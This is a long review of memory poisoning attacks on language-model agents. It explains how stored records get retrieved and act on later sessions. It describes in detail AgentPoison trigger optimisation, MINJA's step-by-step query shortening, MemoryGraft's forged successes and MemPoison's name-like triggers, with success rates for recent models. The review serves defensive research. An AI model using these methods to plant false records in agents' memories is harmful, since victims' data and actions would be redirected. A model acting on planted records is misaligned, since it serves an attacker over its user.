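# Memory poisoning of language-model agents and the trust models place in their own stored records

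## How agents store and reuse memories, and what it means to trust them

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI agents that keep records of their work. An agent is a program built around a large language model. The model reads a request, takes actions such as searching the web or sending an email, reads the results and continues until it has finished the task. Many agents save part of what happened in one session and read it back in later ones. An attacker who gets a false or malicious record into that store can change what the agent does weeks later, without having access to the model or being present when the damage happens.

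Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and check doubtful ones, so it is not obvious why a planted record would get past that training. Models may trust their own memory more than other text, or there may be a simpler cause, such as a tendency to follow any text they receive. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how agents store text and where it goes when they read it again.

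### The context window and the memory cycle

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. When a session ends, the window empties, and the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, do not change. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of the field, lists fixed windows and static weights among the limits that make memory necessary. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory, which rediscovers the layout of the code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

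A longer context window helps only within a session. Nothing in it carries over to the next conversation by itself, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. Models also recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material near the beginning or end. Du cites one test on linked tasks spread over several sessions, in which the completion rate fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a long context alone replaced the agent's memory.

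Developers therefore attach a memory store, a database or a folder of files that outlives the session. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write its use as two equations. Let M be the store and U the user's input in one session, that is, a question together with any attached document. After the session the store becomes

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

where W is the write step, which turns the interaction into records. In a later session with a new input U′, the model G produces the answer

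y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

where R is retrieval, the selection of records for the new task. The old document does not appear in the second equation. It can affect the later answer only through whatever record W made of it.

Agents commonly write memories in one of two ways. In one, the model itself calls a memory tool during the conversation and decides what to save. In the other, a separate manager, such as the open-source system Mem0, makes that decision and extracts records from the conversation. In either case, the write step usually involves summarising, merging duplicates and resolving contradictions, and each round of summarising loses detail. Du gives the hypothetical example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives one summary but is gone by the third.

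Systems also differ in how they retrieve records. Many convert the request and the records into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then pick the records whose numbers are closest to the request's. Others ask a second model to choose. A third design puts every record into the context, which is how Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT's saved memories.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, runs the full cycle of retrieving and writing memories. Each session starts with a fresh context window. The software places the retrieved records before the user's request, and the agent does the task. The memory system then receives the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and makes new records from them. The agent's own actions therefore affect what is stored, and if it obeys a planted record, the memory system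 may record that it did so.

### What the stores contain

The oldest kind of store is a document collection for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using passages retrieved from manuals, articles or company files. People wrote those documents, and the model normally only reads them. An agent's memory holds tool logs, user corrections and half-finished plans, which Du calls "living interaction records". An attacker has to get a text into a document collection to poison it, but when an agent saves its own memories automatically, the text can poison them if the agent merely comes across it while working.

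A store of past examples records earlier tasks and how the agent solved them, so that the agent can imitate those solutions. After verifying a routine, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saved it as runnable code and reused it later. A poisoned example doesn't have to contain an instruction. Lin and colleagues describe attacks in which a harmful procedure enters the store as a past success and the agent repeats it.

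Agents extract facts about users from their conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that synthesises a user's preferences, projects and constraints from their ChatGPT conversations, with a summary that the user can inspect and correct. Extraction often turns several events into one conclusion. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects the date format on three occasions, and the store then holds a statement that the user prefers day before month. This statement is more useful than the three corrections, but it doesn't show that they were its source.

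Notes that the model writes for itself are the loosest form of memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory in which its model Claude creates, edits and deletes files, recording progress and lessons for later sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, write instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and Claude writes a separate "auto memory" of build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has picked up.

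A raw transcript, the unedited text of a session, shows the actual wording of an email the model read, whereas a self-written note contains only the model's own account of it. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, described a tool that ChatGPT used to write short notes about the user. Willison later reported that Claude's chat memory, as of September 2025, searched the user's actual past conversations and produced no summaries.

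### Rank, and where stored text lands

Here, "trained values" means the dispositions to refuse to act, to check or to warn that a model acquired in training. Developers also try to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which text prevails when texts from different sources conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with the formal version. One common ranking, set out in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), puts the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) first, followed by the user's messages, the conversation history and then tool results, which include web pages and emails that the agent has opened. That paper also divides every message into an instruction part and a data part. An email is normally all data, so the agent should read it and report on it but not follow any instructions in it.

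Designers choose which levels a hierarchy has. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, from highest to lowest priority: platform rules, the developer's prompt, per-user configuration, the user's message, and data and tool outputs. Neither ranking has a level called memory. A stored preference could plausibly count as per-user configuration, which would place it above the user's current message.

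The position of the stored text depends on the product. ChatGPT's saved notes appear in the system prompt, according to Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's account. Claude's memory tool returns its files as tool results, which rank lowest, but Anthropic's interface also adds an instruction to the system prompt to view the memory directory before doing anything else. The CLAUDE.md files arrive as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration".

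So a sentence's rank can change when it is stored in memory and retrieved. It enters as part of an email, at tool level, and may return weeks later at the level of the user or even the developer. Whether models then obey it more is an empirical question. Models don't follow the hierarchy reliably in any case. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give a lower-ranked request more internal weight than the system instruction it conflicts with.

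### Injection now, poisoning later

Indirect prompt injection is an older attack than memory poisoning. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or an email, and the agent mistakes them for instructions it should follow. Evaluations usually measure the effect within one session.

Memory poisoning often begins the same way, though an attacker with access to the store can also plant a record directly. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. An agent without memory that falls for this may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

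The delay makes the attack harder to detect. The email may cause no harm when it arrives, and when the invoice goes out there is no suspicious email to find. Lin and colleagues observe that a detector that checks one turn at a time cannot cover both the start and the end of such an attack. If a separate memory manager writes the records after the conversation, the model that talks to the user may have no chance to reject them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of these attacks, finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning.

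However, the delay makes the attack harder. While an injected instruction has to work only once, a poisoned record has to survive the write step, be retrieved in the right later session, and still influence the model's behavior.

### Success as a product of three factors

Pulipaka and colleagues treat these as three conditions that must all hold, which gives

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved if stored) × P(acted on if retrieved).

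The three factors are the injection rate, the retrieval rate and the use rate. (Pulipaka and colleagues call the last "adversarial usage rate"; Yang and colleagues call the first two insertion and retrieval success, and report the last as "reach" given retrieval.)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the write step saves the false preference from the invoice email in 90% of attempts. If the preference was saved, the agent retrieves it 90% of the time when the user next asks to send an invoice. If the model sees the preference, it forwards the invoice 60% of the time. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49.

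Only the 0.6 measures how much the model trusts the record when it acts. The injection rate depends on how the write step handles the email, which may also involve trust, but in the email rather than the record, and possibly by a different model. The retrieval rate depends mostly on the search. If an engineer improved the write step so that it saved the false preference only 45 times in 100, overall success would fall to 0.24, but the model would trust its records as much as before. Conversely, attacks on an agent with rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 would succeed only 15% of the time, even though the agent acted on every planted record it retrieved. Measured rates differ widely between models and memory systems, so an overall success rate reveals little about trust unless it is broken down into these three rates.

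Multiplying the stage rates gives the exact end-to-end rate only if researchers measure each rate among the attempts that passed the previous stage. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately to get comparable samples for every model, so they also report full end-to-end rates. A stored record also has more than one chance to take effect. In the invoice example, if the record exists, each later invoice leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Over five invoices, assuming independence, the chance that at least one leaks is 0.9 × (1 − 0.46⁵), or 0.88. Yang and colleagues therefore report both the share of later tasks affected and the share of runs with at least one affected task, which is much larger.

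Even a high use rate does not by itself show that a model trusts its memory. The model might have taken the same action without the record, so careful studies include a no-memory baseline, in which the same model does the same task with nothing supplied from the store. The model might also have obeyed the same sentence in a web page. It would help to know whether the model re-vets the record, meaning that it judges the record's source and the action it calls for again before acting, and if not, why.

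### Four explanations

Models may place special trust in memory, obeying stored text because it is stored when they would obey the same words less elsewhere. Developers have given them some reason to do this. Anthropic instructs Claude in a system prompt to check its memory before any other work, and OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT partly on whether it uses remembered facts correctly. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may also come to trust an instruction because, as poisoned records accumulate in memory, the instruction can start to look like an established requirement or a precedent.

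A simpler explanation for why agents act on poisoned memories is that models tend to comply with any text in their context. Prompt injection has shown that models follow instructions from many kinds of sources. On this account, a memory store is another such source, and differs only in that its contents persist. If this is right, trust in memory is not a separate problem, and defenses that stop injection when a model reads text should also work on retrieved records.

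The third account is source loss, in which the stored claim no longer shows who made it or what authority they had to make it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call the resulting failure "authority collapse" and illustrate it with two histories. In one, the user says that they live in Seattle. In the other, a third party says so and the user never confirms it. Both produce the record that the user lives in Seattle, though only the user's own statement could justify changing their profile. The failure can occur even when the stored claim is true. For example, a calendar can correctly show that an hour is free without showing that the user means to book it. On this account, the model may be reasoning well from the record it has, because the text that would have made it more cautious was lost when the record was written.

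Finally, the model may keep its values but act on a false premise. If the user really did want invoices forwarded to that address, forwarding them would be ordinary good service, so a model that believes this has no reason to refuse. In OpenAI's example, once ChatGPT knows that a user is vegetarian, it should act consistently with that preference. An agent that forwards the invoices does the same with a preference someone else made up. Pulipaka and colleagues interpret their own results similarly. Poisoned records worked best when they resembled useful background to the task, so that the model could use them while still appearing to serve the user. They call this "contextual assimilation".

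The accounts lead to different expectations when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | The same text appears outside memory | The record names a stranger's email as its source | The act is one the model refuses even when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special trust in memory | The model acts on it less often | Little change, since the trust attaches to the store | A record can overcome the refusal |
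| General compliance | No difference | Little change | A record does no better than the same text elsewhere |
| Source loss | No difference, if both versions hide the source | The model acts on it much less often | No prediction of its own |
| False premise, values intact | No difference, if both versions make the wish equally believable | The model acts on it less often, since the email is poor evidence of the user's wishes | The refusal holds |

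Several of these explanations can be true together. Source loss is an obvious way for a false premise to arise, because a record that no longer mentions the email it came from reads like something the user said. General compliance and special trust can't both be the complete explanation for one model's behavior, but a model could follow most text in its context and follow stored text somewhat more.

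This makes simple comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model acts on a sentence in 50 of 100 runs when it appears in an email and in 60 when it is retrieved from memory. The extra ten could reflect special trust in memory, or they could be the effect of source loss, since the email shows a stranger's address and the memory record does not. A third condition would help, in which the record stays in memory but includes a line identifying the email it came from. If the model still acts on it 60 times, the increase is probably due to trust in memory itself; if the count drops to 50, the increase was due to the missing source. None of the three conditions would show whether the model had overridden a trained value, since forwarding an invoice is something it would do for the user anyway. To test that, the planted record must contain a request that the model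 would refuse if it came directly from the user.

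## Experiments that plant records directly or through ordinary queries

The first attacks on stored text targeted document collections. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added a few false texts to a RAG system's documents. Each text had to rank high in the search for a chosen question and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, put the attack's success rate at close to 90% with a handful of planted texts.

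AgentPoison, which Chen and colleagues published the same year, extended the idea to the past examples in an agent's memory. It is a backdoor attack, so the poisoned examples have no effect until a request contains a particular phrase, the trigger. The search then retrieves them and the agent imitates them. The attacker must be able to write to the store and get the trigger into the victim's request.

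### How a trigger steers the search

A search by meaning compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each text. If E(x) is the embedding of a text x, the usual score for a record r against a request q is their cosine similarity,

sim(q, r) = E(q) · E(r) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(r)‖)

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The k records with the highest scores go into the context. A false record therefore has to resemble the request to have any effect. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *MemPoison*, checked this by planting a false claim without a trigger. The memory systems stored it in 87–100% of attempts, but it never ranked first for a test request and never changed an answer.

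An optimised trigger gets around this. It is a short phrase that moves the embedding of any text containing it towards the same small region. Wang and colleagues express this as two quantities to minimise. (The formulas are theirs, but AgentPoison also tunes its trigger for retrieval.) Take B ordinary texts s₁, …, s_B, and let T(τ, sᵢ) be the text sᵢ with the trigger τ worked into it. Let μ be the average embedding of these altered texts, and let c₁, …, c_N be the centres of N clusters of ordinary texts. The two quantities are

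L_conc = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖E(T(τ, sᵢ)) − μ‖²

L_iso = (1/BN) Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖E(T(τ, sᵢ)) − cₙ‖)

where δ is a safety margin. If L_conc is small, all texts with the trigger lie close together, whatever else they are about. If L_iso is small, they also lie well away from ordinary texts. A request that contains the trigger then lands next to the planted record, while other requests land among the legitimate ones, so the agent works normally most of the time and its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

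Wang and colleagues also ran the attack without L_conc. On one agent, success fell from 95% to 54%, although the share of attempts that were stored hardly changed (98% and 96%). The planted record ranked first for 56% of requests, down from 98%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. The language model received the record less often but was about as likely to act on it when it did.

The same team reran AgentPoison on three agents. Each agent's memory stored text word for word and held 2,000 legitimate records, to which the attacker added one poisoned record, about 0.05% of the total. The attack succeeded on 72% of triggered requests to a personal assistant, 51% to a medical agent and 43% to a financial agent. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and a version of AgentPoison adapted by the developers of a competing attack, so the results may understate what the original could do.

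### MINJA and the agent's own reasoning

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, gave their attacker much less access. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account. It works on agents whose users share one store, so that one user's finished task can come back as an example in another user's session. For a new query q, such an agent retrieves k earlier queries together with the reasoning that answered them, and reads

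(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (q_k, R_k), q

before it writes its own reasoning for q.

An attacker who wants questions about patient A to return data about patient B would ideally plant a record that pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that looks up B. Only the agent can write the reasoning, so the attacker asks about A and adds a false explanation that A's data are now in B's file. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, looks up B and stores the exchange. The attacker then asks again with part of the explanation removed. Because the two queries are so similar, the search retrieves the earlier exchange, and the agent fills in the missing part from it. After several rounds, the explanation is gone from the query but remains in the reasoning, so the stored record looks like a normal question that the agent worked out for itself.

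When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these exchanges and copies them. Language models tend to continue patterns they see in worked examples, a behavior called in-context learning that the designers of these agents rely on. The position of the false explanation also matters. It comes first in the stored reasoning, so once the agent has reproduced it, every later step is a correct way to look up patient B.

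Dong and colleagues tested an agent that queries hospital databases (EHRAgent), a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They report injection rates above 95% throughout and attack success above 70% on most datasets. The injection rate is the share of the attacker's queries for which the agent produced the intended false reasoning. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent stored every exchange. The shopping agent stored only purchases that satisfied the user, but this rule did not block the attacker's records because the attacker was the user.

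Attack success is the share of later test queries about the victim term that led to the false reasoning. It was 57% for swapped patients, 90% for swapped drugs and 69% for multiple-choice questions with either model. For shopping, it was 77% with GPT-4 and 99% with GPT-4o. These six results average 76.8%, but only three are above 70%. The measure combines the retrieval rate with the use rate.

The contents of the store favoured the attacker. In the hospital experiments, the store began with four legitimate records, and Dong and colleagues mixed 15 attack queries with 50 legitimate ones. Each attack query on the patient data went through four rounds of shortening, and EHRAgent stored every round, so the attacker added at least 60 records, compared with 54 legitimate ones. None of the 50 legitimate queries mentioned the victim, patient A, so the search had few good alternatives to the attacker's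 records.

Dong and colleagues varied the number of legitimate queries. On the patient data, the attack's success rate fell from 69% with 25 legitimate queries to 31% with 100, but it hardly changed on the drug and shopping data. They suggest that the patient queries are short and similar in form even when they concern different people, which makes the planted records harder to pick out. A second attacker also did worse on the patient data, succeeding 30% of the time instead of 50%, probably because the first attacker's records crowded out the second's.

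### Stores that already hold legitimate records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested two defences and repeated the patient swap with newer and smaller models. For the swap, they used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false explanation. The baseline used an empty store. They then added six legitimate records of questions the agent had answered correctly, four on general medicine and two on the victim.

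| Store | Records retrieved per query | GPT-4o-mini: injection rate | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: injection rate | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 27% | 7% | 99.95% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 100% | 38% | 98% | 27% |

(The attacker sent two queries in the top two rows and four in the others. With three records retrieved, the extra queries made no significant difference.)

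Six legitimate records nearly stopped the attack. The search in this experiment compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A correctly answered question about the victim is closer to a clean new question than one with a false explanation attached, so the legitimate records filled the places in the search results. When the search retrieved ten records, the results included false ones again.

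The two injection rates in the table don't seem to measure the same thing. For GPT-4o-mini, Sunil and colleagues attribute the drop to 27% to the false records no longer being selected for the context, so the figure would be a retrieval rate. For Llama, they describe the rate as the share of false records that the agent accepted into the store. If the GPT-4o-mini figures are retrieval rates, dividing attack success by them gives a rough use rate of 62% with an empty store and between 25% and 40% with legitimate records present. The model seems to have followed the false examples less often even when they were in its context, because correct ones were there too. One pair of patients is too little to settle this, but the result fits the idea that the model follows whichever pattern its examples support best.

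These results qualify Dong and colleagues' figures more than they contradict them. MINJA works well when the attacker is the main source of records about the victim. That could easily be true for a new patient or a product that nobody has searched for, but it probably isn't for a patient with a long history. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in hospital systems with millions of records, but six records can't establish that, and most real systems search by embedding rather than edit distance.

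### Forged successes

MINJA targets one named patient or product. In MemoryGraft, Srivastava and He tried to spread bad working habits across ordinary tasks, with no trigger and no particular victim. They used DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT, with GPT-4o as its model. The attacker supplies a document that looks like project notes and contains code. When the agent runs the code, this creates a store of supposed past successes.

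Srivastava and He tested an agent whose memory store held 110 records. A hundred described sound practice, such as how to remove duplicate rows. The other ten were poisoned. They recommended shortcuts, including skipping validation, running scripts from remote servers and uploading data to outside addresses, and were labelled as validated and safe. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records in total, and 23 of these (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store.

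This was partly because the agent ran two searches, one by shared words and one by embedding, and kept the results of both, so a planted record had to rank well in only one. The attackers had also phrased their records as answers to common questions, such as how to check a file's format quickly, and the 12 requests were about similar topics.

Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval. They did not count how often GPT-4o skipped a check or uploaded a file after retrieving a poisoned record. In terms of the three-factor formula, the experiment gives a high retrieval rate but no use rate. It also assumes an agent that runs code it finds in a document, and an attacker who can get an agent to do that has little need to poison its memory.

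### Records that survive selective writing

The agents in the MINJA and MemoryGraft experiments kept whole exchanges or complete records. Systems such as Mem0 instead extract facts, reword them and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on this kind of memory, again with 2,000 legitimate records and one poisoned one. Their own attack, MemPoison, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that Gao and colleagues published in July 2026. The table gives attack success for the personal, medical and financial agents, in that order.

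| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store, text kept word for word | 72%, 51%, 43% | 45%, 6%, 29% | 99%, 94%, 92% |
| A-Mem | 31%, 8%, 6% | 26%, 11%, 17% | 89%, 90%, 90% |
| LangMem | 2%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 3%, 1% | 83%, 77%, 79% |
| Mem0 | 2%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 3%, 14% | 95%, 94%, 91% |

The older attacks fail because of how the memory system processes text before storing it. An AgentPoison trigger is unrelated in meaning to the false claim beside it, so the write step may drop the trigger as noise or store the two as separate facts. The write step may also reword the trigger, which then no longer matches the one in the victim's request. MINJA depends on a chain of reasoning, which extraction breaks up. The comparison puts MINJA at a disadvantage, though, because it uses a single poisoned record and the attack was designed to plant far more.

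MemPoison gets its trigger through the write step by making it look worth keeping. The attacker joins the trigger and the claim in a single statement so that the system extracts them as one fact. The trigger also resembles the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually leave names unchanged when they rewrite text. Without the joining statement, success on Mem0 fell to zero for all three agents. With the statement included, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time after 40 further rounds of harmless conversation, during which the system merged, updated or deleted memories.

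Wang and colleagues also tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for reading the memories and answering. Overall success ranged from 82% to 95%. Dividing by the share of requests for which the planted record ranked first gives a use rate of roughly 85–97%. So the use rate stays high in models from 2026, at least for records of this kind.

A further test used Hermes Agent, an open-source agent in which the same model answers the user and decides what to save. The attacker told it, in ordinary chat, that the user preferred a certain harmful medical recommendation. GPT-4o stored the record every time, and the attack succeeded in 96% of attempts. With GPT-5.4 the figures were 83% and 71%. Claude Opus 4.6 stored the record in only 20% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 12%, compared with 92% and 88% when a separate memory system had written the records.

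Wang and colleagues infer that safety training does more to stop a model from storing harmful material than to stop it from using that material once stored. That would matter a great deal for the question of trust, but the two tests differ in more than who wrote the records. They ran on different agents, and the medical claim may have looked more suspicious than the claims in the earlier test. Even if the inference is right, it fits several explanations. Claude may trust its memory more than it trusts a conversation, or it may have judged both texts fairly and found more reason for doubt in the conversation than in the tidy sentence the memory system extracted.

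*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of two other attacks from that year that change the form of the planted text. It needs only a single interaction. The planted record combines an anchor, which gets it retrieved for a whole topic, with a command that the researchers tuned by computer search until it produced a fixed output. Such a command may not depend on trust in the ordinary sense, because the search selects whatever wording produces the output, whether or not a reader would believe it.

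*MemIncept*, which appeared at the 2026 ICML conference, spreads an attack across several records. Each record comes from a query that looks harmless, but together they push the agent towards the attacker's outcome. The attack selects queries that jointly produce this outcome and resemble the victim's likely requests. It reportedly does much better than single-record attacks and about as well as openly malicious records, and is hard for automated filters and human inspectors to detect. If so, an agent that rechecked its records one at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them.

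### What the records asked for

None of these experiments asked the model for the harmful act directly, so we can only judge from the act itself whether the model would have refused. In most cases it clearly would not have. PoisonedRAG makes a model give a wrong answer to a factual question. Wang and colleagues illustrate AgentPoison with a self-driving system that brakes sharply in normal traffic. The system has to brake routinely, and braking is dangerous here only because nothing is in the way.

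The actions MINJA induces are also ordinary ones for the agent. The hospital agent looks up patient B, as it would for any doctor who asked. The shopping agent buys dental floss for a customer who wanted a toothbrush, and the question-answering agent gives an answer four letters further along the alphabet. The harm in the hospital case could be severe, since the wrong patient's record could lead to the wrong prescription. But the model has no trained reluctance to look up a patient that the planted record would need to overcome. Dong and colleagues expect content filters to miss the attack for a similar reason, since the false reasoning contains nothing that looks harmful.

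MemoryGraft comes closer to testing a stored record against a model's trained values. A careful model might warn a user who asked it to run an unknown remote script or send a dataset to an outside address, and might well object to marking a failed check as passed. But the experiment did not measure what the agent did. The Hermes test is the best evidence in the group, because most of the models followed the stored preference, and a model asked outright to recommend a harmful treatment would probably object or at least add a warning. However, the test did not put the same request plainly to the same models, so it can't show whether the record overcame an objection or the models would have gone along anyway. *MemIncept* and InjecMEM define their goals generally, as an outcome or an output that the attacker picks, which need not be something the model would refuse.

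### Imitation without special trust

Papers in this literature often refer to agents' "trust" in their records, but they mostly assume it. Srivastava and He assume that the agent treats retrieved records as trusted successes, and they cite MINJA as having shown that agents take their memories for "ground truth". MINJA showed that agents imitate retrieved examples, which is a weaker claim because a model can copy an example without evaluating its source.

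A model's general tendency to follow its prompt is enough to explain the copying. Dong and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BadChain, in which Xiang and colleagues put poisoned examples directly into the model's prompt. The model produced the attacker's output whenever the trigger appeared, even though there was no memory store.

MINJA contains similar evidence. In its opening round, the false explanation is part of a user's message, and no poisoned record exists yet. The agent must usually accept the explanation at this stage, because the injection rate could not otherwise exceed 95%. So the agent didn't need to see the claim in its memory to accept it, though it might accept it more readily there.

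Source loss is also a deliberate part of the MINJA attack. At first, the store shows that a user made the claim about patient A's data. Once the message is shortened, the claim appears only in the agent's own reasoning, and a later reader can't see that an outsider supplied it. Nobody has tested whether the agent would copy the record less often if the original message stayed attached.

The lower success rates in stores with many legitimate records don't show which explanation is right either. Legitimate records make the attack less successful by taking up places in the context and giving the model a better pattern to copy. A model that placed special trust in memory would show the same drop, because it would trust the legitimate records too.

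These studies compare a poisoned store with a clean one, or one attack with another, and in all of them the model sees the poisoned examples only as memories. The results therefore can't show whether a model trusts its own records more than other text. Testing that would require giving the same model the same poisoned examples presented as its own past work, as examples from the user, and as text from a web page.

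## Experiments in which the agent reads poisoned content and stores it itself

Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only a document, such as a web page or a shared file, that a user later asks an assistant about. Unlike the attackers in the previous experiments, this one cannot write to the agent's store or send it queries. The attack succeeds if the assistant saves a false memory about the user while answering and then acts on it in a later conversation that doesn't include the document.

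### One payload for many documents

Pulipaka and colleagues wanted a single payload (the passage an attacker adds to a document) that would work with any document and any false memory. They used one language model, Kimi K2.5, to propose wordings, which they tested on a small model. In a separate role as critic, Kimi K2.5 reviewed the failures before the next attempt. After about 200 rounds they had 30 candidates, which they narrowed to one through trials on two Claude models. They used its wording unchanged throughout the tests.

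The test set has 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents come from 15 sources, including court rulings, patents, emails and program code. In 500 pairs, the memory is what the researchers call a behavior goal, which concerns the user's tastes, opinions or circumstances, for example that the user prefers one soft drink or owes a large credit card debt. The other 200 are agent-action goals, which would change what an agent does with its tools. One would raise the threshold for a security alarm from 5 failed logins to 50, and another would leave a liability clause out of job offers.

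In each trial, the user asks an ordinary question about the document. A second model then judges whether any memory the assistant saved conveys what the attacker intended, since saving a harmless memory doesn't count as a successful attack.

For the later stages, the researchers placed 400 of the false memories, 200 of each kind, in new sessions. They tested the behavior memories in conversations of three to six turns, and put the agent-action memories in the memory file of a simulated workspace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can handle files and run commands. Half of the tasks were on the same topic as the false memory but did not call for what the attacker wanted, and the other half were unrelated to it.

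### What the models saved

The table shows results for the setting in which the model decides what to save. The columns headed "user asks" come from a preparatory step in which Pulipaka and colleagues explicitly told each model to save the 400 false memories, so that the later tests would have realistic wording.

| Model | Behavior: from a document | Behavior: user asks | Agent action: from a document | Agent action: user asks |
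|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 83% | 97.0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 98% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 93% | 6.5% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 100% | 67.0% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 100% | 81.0% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 68% | 88.5% | 99.5% |

The researchers did not design this as a comparison between user requests and instructions hidden in documents, and a tuned payload is a different text from a plain request. Still, GPT-5.4 saved more false memories when the instruction was hidden in a document than when the user asked, and DeepSeek did the same with behavior goals. Under an instruction hierarchy, the document should have had far less authority than the user, so for these models the wording mattered more than the rank of the source. Claude showed the opposite pattern most clearly, saving over half of the agent-action memories when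 the user asked but hardly any when the instruction was in a document.

Agent-action goals were harder to plant than behavior goals in every model. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more sensitive to an explicit request to send data away than to something that looks like a preference. Consistent with this, data theft and remote takeover were among the hardest agent-action goals to plant. However, Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the payload only on behavior goals, which may account for part of the gap.

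The rates also depend heavily on the quality of the attack. As a baseline, the researchers used an earlier method that places the false memory inside an invented customer review. On behavior goals, it succeeded in 3% of trials on GPT-5.4, 4% on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude, but in 62–79% on the other three models. Testing the GPT models with this attack alone would have made them seem nearly immune.

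The software around the model also affected how many false memories it saved. Each company presents documents and memory tools to its model in its own format, and Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed these formats, partly from leaked system prompts. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in Claude's or Gemini's format than in its own. Claude still rejected most agent-action goals in more permissive formats, which suggests that its resistance comes at least partly from training.

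In a second setting, a separate memory manager writes the records. It receives the user's question and the assistant's answer, but not the document, so a false memory can reach the store only if the assistant repeats it in the answer. Most of the rates were lower in this setting. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 99% to 80% on behavior goals and from 97% to 62% on agent-action goals.

In a smaller test, the researchers passed the same transcripts to five different managers, none of which talks to the user. The share of false memories stored, pooled over all six assistants, ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Source loss is also built into this setup, because the manager reads the claim in the assistant's words and never sees the file it came from.

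Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants, using cases chosen from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The selection of cases explains why the figure for Claude looks inconsistent with the table. The results show that laboratory successes carry over to real products, but the tests don't measure how often a fresh attack would work there. They measured only whether the assistants saved the false memory.

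### What the models did with the memories later

A separate model read the user's new request and picked the relevant memories to supply. It picked the false memory for 90–98% of related tasks. For unrelated tasks, it picked it in 3–8% of conversations and 13–18% of agent tasks. The next table gives the use rate. Each figure is based on 100 tasks, so figures near 50% have a margin of error of up to ten points.

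| Model | Related: behavior | Related: agent action | Unrelated: behavior | Unrelated: agent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 83% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 89% | 5% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% | 82% | 5% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | 80% | 6% | 11% |

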